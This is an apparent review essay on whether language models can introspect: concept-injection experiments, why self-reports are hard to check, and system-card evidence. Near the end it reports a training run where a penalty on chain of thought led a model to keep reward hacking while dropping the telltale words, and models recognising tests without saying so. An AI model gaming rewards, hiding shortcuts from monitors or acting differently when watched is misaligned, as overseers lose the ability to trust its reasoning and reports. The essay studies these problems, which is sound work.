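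Singh and colleagues separated the two possibilities by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say was somehow related to that concept. They call this the "gaslight" condition. Models could choose from either two answers (an injection or nothing) or three (an injection, manipulation through the text, or nothing).

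| Model | With two options | With three options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Detected injections with few false alarms, but also reported them in gaslight trials | Close to guessing, with a preference for "injection" |
| Qwen-3-32B | The same | Mostly answered that nothing had happened |
| Gemma-3-27B | Largely repeated Lindsey's result | Failed to separate the two manipulations |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Almost never reported an injection | Failed |

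Singh and colleagues point out that if the two-option version of the test measures introspection, Llama-3.1-70B is much better at it than the Claude model Lindsey tested. That is hard to believe of an open model from 2024, so there is reason to doubt that this version measures introspection.

The model's confusion is fairly easy to defend when it has only two options. If someone tells a model that it is obsessed with bread, and it can answer only that a researcher has put a thought in its mind or that nothing has happened, the first answer is arguably closer to the truth.

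The failure with three options is more damaging, because the instruction about the obsession is in the prompt. But it may be a failure to identify causes. Processing the instruction also puts the concept of bread into the model's activations, so a model with a perfect view of its activations might detect bread in both kinds of trial and would have to check the prompt to determine how it got there. Similarly, someone can feel dizzy without knowing whether wine or a rocking boat is the cause.

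Singh and colleagues accept part of this defence, agreeing that a genuine monitor could represent what is in its states without knowing where the content came from. They also think developers could probably train models to tell the two manipulations apart, and that a model could learn to do so just by recognizing the typical signature of an injection. Success on their own test would therefore not establish introspection in their sense, which also requires one representation to be about another. They conclude that success on Lindsey's test isn't enough to show that models monitor their states, but they don't conclude that models lack the ability.

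### Why models guess "apple"

When a model detects an injection but names the wrong concept, its mistake can indicate whether it had partial information about the right one. If the injected concept is "ocean", a model with partial information should guess something related, like "river" or "ship".

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen and Llama and found that the models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%, and "dog" ranked high for both. Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. "Apple" seems to be a default for Qwen, which gave it a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word". Llama rarely said "apple" in response to the same request, so its preference for the word is harder to explain.

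Both models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concept. At the layer where detection worked best, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, but its rate of correct names did not exceed 13.9% at any layer. Neither model gave a false alarm in ordinary trials, but with only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%, respectively.

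Wrong guesses come only from trials in which naming failed, so they can't reveal how a model finds the right word in the others. Lederman and Mahowald ran three further experiments to find out:

- **Giving the concept away.** In the usual setup, the model replies "Ok" after hearing about the experiment. The researchers replaced this with the concept, such as "Bread", before asking whether it detected an injection. Neither model gave a false alarm in trials without an injection. In trials with one, the hint improved naming more than detection. The largest gains for Qwen were 17.7 percentage points in naming and 11.4 in detection.
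- **Stopping the injection before the reply.** Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but if the injection was in the middle or later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often.
- **Timing the guess.** Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply on average. Its correct ones came later, after an average of 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Together these results suggest that the model detects a disturbance early, while the continuing injection gradually shifts its wording towards the right concept. If so, the correct names in Lindsey's experiment added less evidence than they seemed to, and the detection is what needs explaining. Lindsey did not claim that the same process produced both the detection and the naming.

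Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may be aware that something affected them and then make up a plausible story about what it was. Lederman and Mahowald tentatively conclude that open models seem able to introspect about their internal states, even though the mechanism is largely insensitive to the content of those states.

Lederman and Mahowald's own controls make this conclusion tentative. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself, so they focused on layers and strengths where this happened less. Even at one of these settings, Qwen said in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made any of these other claims, which is the main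 evidence that it was doing more than agreeing. However, choosing settings where the model rarely said that others had been injected favours this result. Lederman and Mahowald also say that they interpreted the control about other models differently in an earlier version of their work, and later decided that the analysis was incomplete.

### A mechanism inside Gemma

Outputs alone may not show whether detection is a general loss of confidence or something more specialized, so Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. They found two groups of features that have opposing effects.

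Features called gates are active by default and make the model answer "no". Features called evidence carriers appear in the layers just after the injection and become more active as it gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each sensitive to disturbances in a particular direction. Some match the injected concept, such as features for geological terms after an injection of "granite", while others respond to things like interjections in informal text. When enough evidence carriers are active, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes".

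The researchers tested this by changing the features. On trials with an injection, resetting the leading gates to their values from ordinary trials reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers copied the gates' values from injection trials into ordinary ones, the model falsely claimed to detect an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Removing the 200 features that most strongly promoted "yes" had no meaningful effect on detection, which is evidence against the explanation that injections simply make the model more likely to say yes.

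Geometry provides more evidence against it. If an injection worked by pushing activations along a single "yes" direction d, its effect would depend on v · d, where v is the injected vector. Take two concepts, A and B, and inject the difference between their vectors. Because

(A − B) · d = −(B − A) · d

at most one of the two differences could push the model towards yes. But for pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, both differences triggered detection 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for pairs it detected badly. This also fits Lindsey's puzzling finding that the negative of a concept vector worked about as well as the vector itself. A rule that measured only the size of the disturbance would respond to both directions too, but Macar and colleagues say that they ruled out the size of the vectors as an explanation.

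They agree with Lederman and Mahowald that detection and naming are mostly separate. Detection was best when they injected concepts into the middle layers, while naming kept improving towards the later layers. They also measured naming by starting the model's reply with words saying it had detected a thought about something. Setting the gates back to normal reduced the rate of correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

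The gates seem to develop in post-training. The original, pretrained Gemma claimed to detect injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. To find out which part of post-training matters, the researchers used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage. The ability appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely than the other. The researchers then ran their own short training on an earlier version of OLMo:

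| Training | Detection rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Pairs of replies, favouring the preferred one | +14.4 points |
| The preferred replies only | −13.5 points |
| Pairs of replies, favouring the worse one | −21.8 points |

The subject of the replies hardly mattered. No one had trained the model to detect injections, and it isn't clear why comparing ordinary replies would teach it to.

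This mechanism collects weak signs of disturbance from many directions and uses them to cancel a default answer, which is more elaborate than applying a single threshold. But it could still be a detector of anything unusual, as Singh and colleagues suspect. They cite the work as a first step towards the evidence they are asking for, that a process inside the network represents the model's own states. Measuring the gates during gaslight trials would help by showing whether a strange instruction suppresses them as an injection does.

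### Signals that fade before the answer

In most of these experiments, the injection is still active while the model replies. A *Latent Introspection* researcher objected to this in a comment on *Introspection or entropy?*, because a constant injection adds noise and makes the model more likely to name the concept.

Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues avoid the problem in their own study. They fix the text of the first part of a conversation in advance, and inject a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processes that part. They then remove the injection and ask the question, so the only remaining trace of the injection is in the model's stored activations from the first part.

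Giving the model a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the summary of Lindsey's paper, raised the probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%. Without an injection, the probability was 0.2% with the plain question and 0.8% with the document. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to the activations of earlier layers, to see what the model would have answered if its computation had stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar drop in their larger models. The drop shows that the network can contain information that a final answer of "no" doesn't reveal, but it doesn't show that the model had concluded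 anything at layer 60.

Post-training may partly explain why models fail to report injected concepts, because it teaches them to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations linked to refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% in one setting. False alarms rose much less, from 0% to 7.3%, so greater willingness to say yes can't explain the whole improvement. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider two other possibilities, that models learned to expect such denials from their original training text, or that they default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. They did not test any of the three explanations.

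The effect of the prompt is hard to interpret. If the document helped because the model learned how to examine its earlier states, then accurate information should matter, but it often didn't:

- When the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had altered the model's weights instead of its activations, the document raised accuracy to 84%, compared with 70% for the correct description. (Accuracy here is the average of the scores on trials with and without an injection, so guessing gets 50%.)
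- When the prompt only asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient, accuracy was 68% without any document and 84% with meaningless filler text.
- In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

*Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a summary of the work, reports that poetic prompts about resonance and echoes also shifted the model's answers. The model apparently can't tell altered weights from altered activations, which fits Singh and colleagues' view that models don't detect interventions as such. The question about salience is easier to answer without introspection, since an injected concept may simply be salient.

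The controls also did not fully rule out loss of confidence as an explanation. Injections hardly affected answers to questions with obvious answers, but they raised "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions that often confuse people, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, answers to these questions shifted more than answers to the question about injections.

In the strongest result, the model identified some of the concepts the researchers had injected. They gave it a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked for the number of the injected one. The injection was over and the answer was a digit, so the vector couldn't help by making the concept's name more likely. When the researchers used the best prompt and read the answer from a late layer, the model picked programming 99.9% of the time when that was the injected concept, death 89% and truth 86%, but it never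 picked cats or bread.

The researchers summarized these answers with mutual information, which measures how much the answer reveals about the injected concept. The maximum for nine equally likely concepts is

log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits

and the model achieved 1.66 bits, roughly equivalent to narrowing nine possibilities down to three.

This seems to conflict with the finding that models detect injections without being able to identify their content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may leave traces that affect the model's choice without the model recognizing them as signs of an injection. A person who has recently heard the word "ocean" might pick it from a list for no reason they could name. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and add that naming was most accurate with a prompt under which detection was no better than guessing. In Qwen-32B, prompts that improved detection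 generally improved naming too, but the relationship was too weak to be reliable in the two larger models they tested. They claim that models can report interventions on their activations, but explicitly don't claim that models monitor their own thinking.

### What training can prove

If a model has the information but rarely uses it in its answer, a little training might help. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) fine-tuned a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, which went from detecting 1.2% of injections to reliably detecting and naming them. Each injection lasted a single token, so the model had to detect it and still report it several words later. Macar and colleagues describe similar work by Rivera and Africa, whose best model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts that hadn't appeared in its training, without false alarms.

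These results show that a network can learn to turn a disturbance into a correct report. They are weaker evidence about models without this fine-tuning because, as Singh and colleagues warn, the fine-tuning may have created the ability.

Macar and colleagues have a better argument that the ability was already there. They trained a single list of numbers and added it to one layer of Gemma, whatever the input. For 100 concepts that weren't in the training data, detection rose by about 75 percentage points and correct naming by about 55, still with no false alarms. Because the added numbers were the same in every trial, the information about whether a concept had been injected, and which one, must have come from the rest of the network. The researchers think the addition mainly makes the model more assertive in reporting what it detects.

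Even so, the network could have supplied only a general signal of disturbance, which training taught the model to call an injected thought. A stronger test would train a model on injections and then ask it about something else that researchers can check, such as whether a hint changed its answer. Improvement on that question would suggest that training had given the model broader access to its internal states. Rivera and Africa also found that training made their models worse at refusing requests, which Macar and colleagues see as a sign that refusing and reporting internal states work against each other in current models.

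### Shiller's review of a year of results

In a December 2026 review, Shiller repeated the experiments and tested how much of the results the rival explanations could account for. Shiller also examined whether models give wrong answers because they have learned to see themselves as AI systems without mental states. The review concludes that such complicating factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and "generally undermine the case" for it.

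This conclusion depends on whether one expects training to produce introspection. Shiller assumes that we shouldn't expect this of current training methods, so a simpler explanation that fits most of the data is preferable. Someone who thought training was likely to produce introspection could read the same mixed results as signs of a weak and unreliable ability. Shiller also says that definitive conclusions aren't yet possible.

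Evidence from open models is also an imperfect guide to the leading closed models, which outsiders can't test. Opus 4.1 passed a control for a bias toward answering yes, which some small open models fail, but Lindsey counted its answers instead of measuring the gap between yes and no. Anthropic already has the access it needs to measure that gap, ask Claude about the wrong concept, and add gaslight trials.

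## Why the self-reports of deployed models are hard to check

When a customer asks a bank's loan model whether it treats applicants from every postcode alike, the reply is hard to check. Nobody deliberately trained the model to treat postcodes in a known way, and the bank may not know how the model treats them. The reply depends partly on the human writing the model was trained on, what its developer taught it to say, and how the customer worded the question. Any of these can produce a confident answer that is unrelated to how the model actually treats postcodes.

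### Learning how introspection sounds

People have written a great deal about their own minds in diaries, poems, interviews and philosophy papers. Perez and Long (2023) argue in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* that a model trained on such text can write "I am in pain" just because people do, so the sentence is weak evidence that the model is in pain. Gemini's claim to have read its elephant poem aloud was a harmless example of the same imitation.

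*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* adds that pre-training does not reward a model for connecting the word "I" with itself. Suppose the training text contains a Reddit thread in which one user asks what others see when they look inward, and another begins, "When I try to examine my visual perception, I". Predicting the rest requires information about what people write in such threads. Information about the model's own activations would be of little help, because "I" refers to the person posting. A model might become good at predicting people by developing internal processes somewhat like theirs, but the essay considers this speculative.

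In reinforcement learning on maths and code, a model learns from text it wrote itself, and detecting that an approach is failing could increase its reward. But it can usually detect this by rereading its work, just as it would detect a mistake in a user's proof.

This argument is about what training encourages, but training sometimes has effects that nobody can explain by what it rewards. For example, OLMo learned to detect injected concepts from comparisons of ordinary replies. The argument is therefore a reason to expect imitation by default, though experiments could still show otherwise for a particular ability.

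Perez and Long suggest measuring how much a model's self-reports imitate its training text. They would use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had been missing from that text. If science fiction about AI were largely responsible for a model's statement that it fears being switched off, the statement would be very weak evidence of fear. They also suggest removing documents that contain words such as "feel" or "consciousness" before training. If the model still described something like experience in roundabout terms, its report would be much harder to dismiss. But the model might be unable to discuss the subject at all, and so much human writing touches on feelings that the filter would probably make the model worse at other tasks. Filtering also comes too late for models already in use.

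Imitation can produce false claims about things much more ordinary than pain. *The Artificial Self* reports that AI systems readily claim to have made hidden choices when they haven't. A person who says "I've thought of a number" in a guessing game normally has one in mind, but a model can write the same sentence without having chosen one. Such a claim can also be true, since Gurnee and colleagues found "soccer" in Claude's activations before it named a sport. The player can't tell from the conversation whether the model has made a choice.

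### Models that don't know which version they are

A model's name and version should be among the easiest facts for it to report about itself. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which AI model they thought they were, and let them give several guesses, each with a probability. The models had no system prompt, the text a developer normally places before a conversation to give the model instructions and background.

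The models could name their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier, such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. In an ordinary chat, the system prompt would have included this information, so a correct answer there shows only that the model can read its prompt.

The models also misjudged their own abilities. Variengien asked them to estimate their score on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and Claude Haiku 5.5, from its smallest tier, gave similar estimates. Recent models generally guessed too low. The estimates barely changed when Variengien gave the models web access and a place to run code so that they could test themselves. Most of the change came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must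 have been released after that date, which an outsider with the same date could also have inferred.

Variengien suggests that these models base their picture of themselves on training text about earlier AI systems. Most text about a model is written after its training, so the text it is trained on describes its weaker predecessors. This would fit Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models predict their own behaviour no better than they predict that of AI agents in general.

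Low estimates of general ability can coexist with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's overconfidence about unsolved conjectures. A model could believe that it is an older, weaker system and still greatly overestimate its chances with the proof it is working on.

Variengien calls these "quick experimental results", and other ways of asking might get better answers. Still, the results are a bad sign for self-reports on harder subjects. According to Variengien, these models had practised on millions of difficult tasks in training, and they apparently retained little knowledge of how well they had done.

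### What developers teach models to say

Developers correct some false self-descriptions in post-training. They have good reason to train a model to say that it is an AI system, because the statement is true and a model that claimed to have a childhood would confuse its users. Post-training becomes a problem when it shapes statements whose truth nobody has established. Perez and Long point out that people who rate a model's replies may reward it for claiming feelings or for denying them, depending on which they prefer to read.

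Training a model to give a particular answer can remove whatever evidence the answer would have contained. The bank can work out how much it should learn from a denial with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(denial if it uses postcodes) / P(denial if it doesn't)

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 20% chance that its loan model uses postcodes, which is odds of 0.25. The bank knows that similar models deny using postcodes 60% of the time when they do use them and 90% of the time when they don't. A denial then lowers the odds to 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.17, or a chance of about 14%. But if the developer has trained the model to deny using postcodes, and it does so 99% of the time whether or not it uses them, the two rates are equal and a denial leaves the chance at 20%.

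A model's denial that it has feelings is evidence only to the extent that the model would be more likely to deny having them if it had none, and nobody knows how likely a denial is in either case. Learned refusals may also affect reports about other internal states. Gemma reported far more of the concepts that researchers had injected into its activations once they removed the direction in those activations linked to refusals.

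Removing a trained denial doesn't necessarily produce an honest answer. The model may just go back to writing what a person would write, as it did before it was trained to give the denial.

### How the format of a conversation changes the answer

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested eight open models of up to 9 billion weights with and without a chat template, the set of markers that chat software puts around each message to separate the user's words from the model's. With the template, the models used more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and less language such as "I feel" than they did without it, even though their weights were the same.

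In three of the models, Maczan also found a direction in the activations that controls the disclaimers. Removing it made the disclaimers less common, and adding it made the models disclaim as if the template were there. Adding a random direction of the same size had little effect.

Maczan's conclusion that what models say about themselves "is not a fact about them" is too broad as a general rule. GPT-4o's reports of its planted preferences were correlated with the weights it was using, and a report can depend on both the format and the fact. Maczan's study measured the tone of the replies, and its results could hold even if the template had no effect on, say, how accurately a model reports its confidence. The finding is still a serious problem for questions about feelings. If a set of markers can change "I feel" to "I'm just an AI", a researcher needs some reason beyond the replies themselves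 to believe one over the other.

Instructions can have a similar effect. A model could think of itself as a set of weights, as a character, or as a family of models that continues from one version to the next. Depending on which it adopts, a plan to replace its weights might seem like death or more like growing older. According to *The Artificial Self*, telling an AI system which of these identities to adopt can change how it acts as much as giving it different goals. A model's answer about whether it minds being replaced may therefore reflect the identity that the prompt suggested.

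To test whether a model is just being agreeable, Perez and Long would ask leading questions in both directions, such as "You're conscious, right?" and "You're not conscious, right?", along with open questions that don't raise the subject. A model that agrees with both leading questions fails the test. They would also ask what the model means and how it knows, and would place more trust in a report that many variants of a model gave independently.

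These checks are better at exposing inaccurate reports than at confirming accurate ones. A model firmly trained to deny something will give the same answer however it is asked. Variants of a model share most of their training text and often their post-training too, so their reports can match because of that shared training even when they are wrong.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

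Training can also change a model's reports unintentionally. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, as when a program recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers.

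If training penalizes a model for mentioning a shortcut in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. Leaving out a few words may be easier than solving a hard problem properly.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| What Google measured | Change during training |
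|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in the chain of thought | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the chain of thought didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If there were 100 hacks in some period at the start of training, and the 26% rise in suspicious features means there were 126 in a similar period at the end, then unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. On these assumptions, the model still mentioned most of its hacks but used far fewer of the telltale words when it did. Anyone who had monitored only the wording would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

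In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in such wording. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since models may find more shortcuts as training goes on anyway. Google took the figures from a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so they don't show how often Gemini 4 Argon conceals shortcuts. Dragan and Popa use the incident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

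How much a model can hide this way depends partly on how well it can control its chain of thought. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

Training can change what a model reports about its decisions without changing the decisions. This can happen to its answers to users' questions as well as to its chain of thought, though the two aren't quite the same. For example, if raters mark down a loan model for admitting that it used a postcode, it may stop admitting this but keep making the same decisions. Hase and Potts also changed reports without changing behaviour, but they made the reports more accurate. They could reward accuracy because they knew whether each hint had changed the model's answer. Someone rating a deployed model's account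 of itself usually has no such record, so they can only reward an account that sounds right.

### From questions with answers to questions without them

Perez and Long propose training a model on questions about itself whose answers researchers can check, then asking it questions whose answers are uncheckable. Their main interest was whether AI systems have experiences or desires that would matter morally. Some of their example questions are much easier to check than others.

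| Question to the model | How researchers could check the answer |
|---|---|
| Do you know the answer to this question? | Ask the question |
| Can you access the internet? | Look at how the developer has set it up |
| Which text in the input most influenced your answer? | Change each part and see what happens |
| Did you check for wheels when deciding whether the picture showed a car? | Look for a wheel feature in the activations, and intervene on it |
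| Do you have any likes or dislikes? | Compare the answer with its choices, which covers only part of the question |
| Do you feel pain? | No agreed method |

Perez and Long hope that a model with enough practice on checkable questions will learn to answer by consulting its internal states, and will do the same when asked about pain. To try to block other ways of getting the answers right, they would remove text about the model from its training data and stop it from estimating its ability by writing out many answers and looking at them.

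Researchers would then test whether training in self-report carries over to new kinds of question by leaving whole categories out of the training. A model might practise on questions about its uncertainty and performance, then answer questions about its internal representations and what influenced its answers. If it did well, it would have applied concepts to itself that the training never covered. The more the new categories differed from the old ones, the more reason its success would give to trust its answers about desire.

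Perez and Long also propose a control for what a model has merely read. A second copy would train on similar questions that aren't about itself, such as the average accuracy on a school maths exam instead of its own accuracy. Researchers would ask both copies whether they have desires and compare the odds of a yes:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

where p₁ is the first copy's probability of saying yes and p₂ is the second's. If the first says yes 30% of the time and the second 20%, the ratio is 0.43 / 0.25, or about 1.7. Perez and Long would count a ratio above 1 as introspective evidence in favour of desires, and a ratio below 1 as evidence against. The comparison is clever, but hundreds of questions that begin "do you" or "can you" might also make a model readier to claim things about itself. They recommend making the two sets of questions as alike as possible for this sort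 of reason.

Later experiments have tried parts of this, with mixed results. Plunkett and colleagues' training carried over to preferences that the researchers had not instilled, while Binder and colleagues' training helped little on tasks unlike those used in training. In both cases, researchers could check the models' answers to the new questions as well as to the training questions.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a reason to expect such gaps. If a model were trained to count how often researchers had copied its activations from one position in the text to the next, it would probably learn to do this very well, using a few attention heads that extract exactly the information needed. Those heads would not help it report a mood or a reason. A network could acquire many such skills without any general ability to examine itself.

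Even perfect results on the left-out categories would not show that a model reports its feelings accurately, because researchers can only leave out questions whose answers they can check. A model that learns to report its uncertainty gets feedback that connects the word "uncertain" to something inside it. The proposed training gives no such feedback for "pain", a word the model knows only from how people use it. Post-training also tends to shape answers about feelings most strongly, so a model could report its wheel features accurately and still recite a trained answer about its feelings.

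Perez and Long aren't confident that the method would work. They acknowledge that the training could alter the states they want to ask about, and as a further check they would look for internal activity that plausibly corresponds to a report. The method seems most useful for ruling reports out, because failing on new checkable questions is a good reason to disregard what a model says about pain, while passing only removes one objection to believing it. Karvonen and colleagues' defence of testing tools on known causes follows the same reasoning.

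### What developers rely on in their system cards

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a document about its abilities and risks. Some cards cover questions for which the model's own account might seem the natural starting point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Anthropic's card for those models includes a model welfare assessment and that the assessment contained few surprises. Stable preferences could produce stable results, but so could consistent training in how a model talks about itself.

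The evidence that has changed Anthropic's conclusions about safety is mostly about behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low". In 2025, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't properly test the faithfulness of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning, which is one reason not to rely on what models write about themselves.

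Anthropic also reads activations to find out whether a model thinks it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual and not mention that it has noticed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an investigator with interpretability tools who reviews each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of the test to a particular choice the model made.

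| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

This method avoids asking the model, but its results depend on the tools and the judge. The natural-language autoencoder that Karvonen and colleagues tested rarely connected causes to behaviour. If the same is true of Anthropic's tools, the judge may be supplying some of the connections. The 43% is also not the share of transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 recognized a test, because a model that recognized one and carried on as normal should score 5 or less.

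Cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic could measure the effect by suppressing the test-related activity and running the same audits again. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar intervention when they swapped soccer for rugby. Comparing the model's behaviour in the two rounds of audits wouldn't require relying on its own report of what it had noticed.
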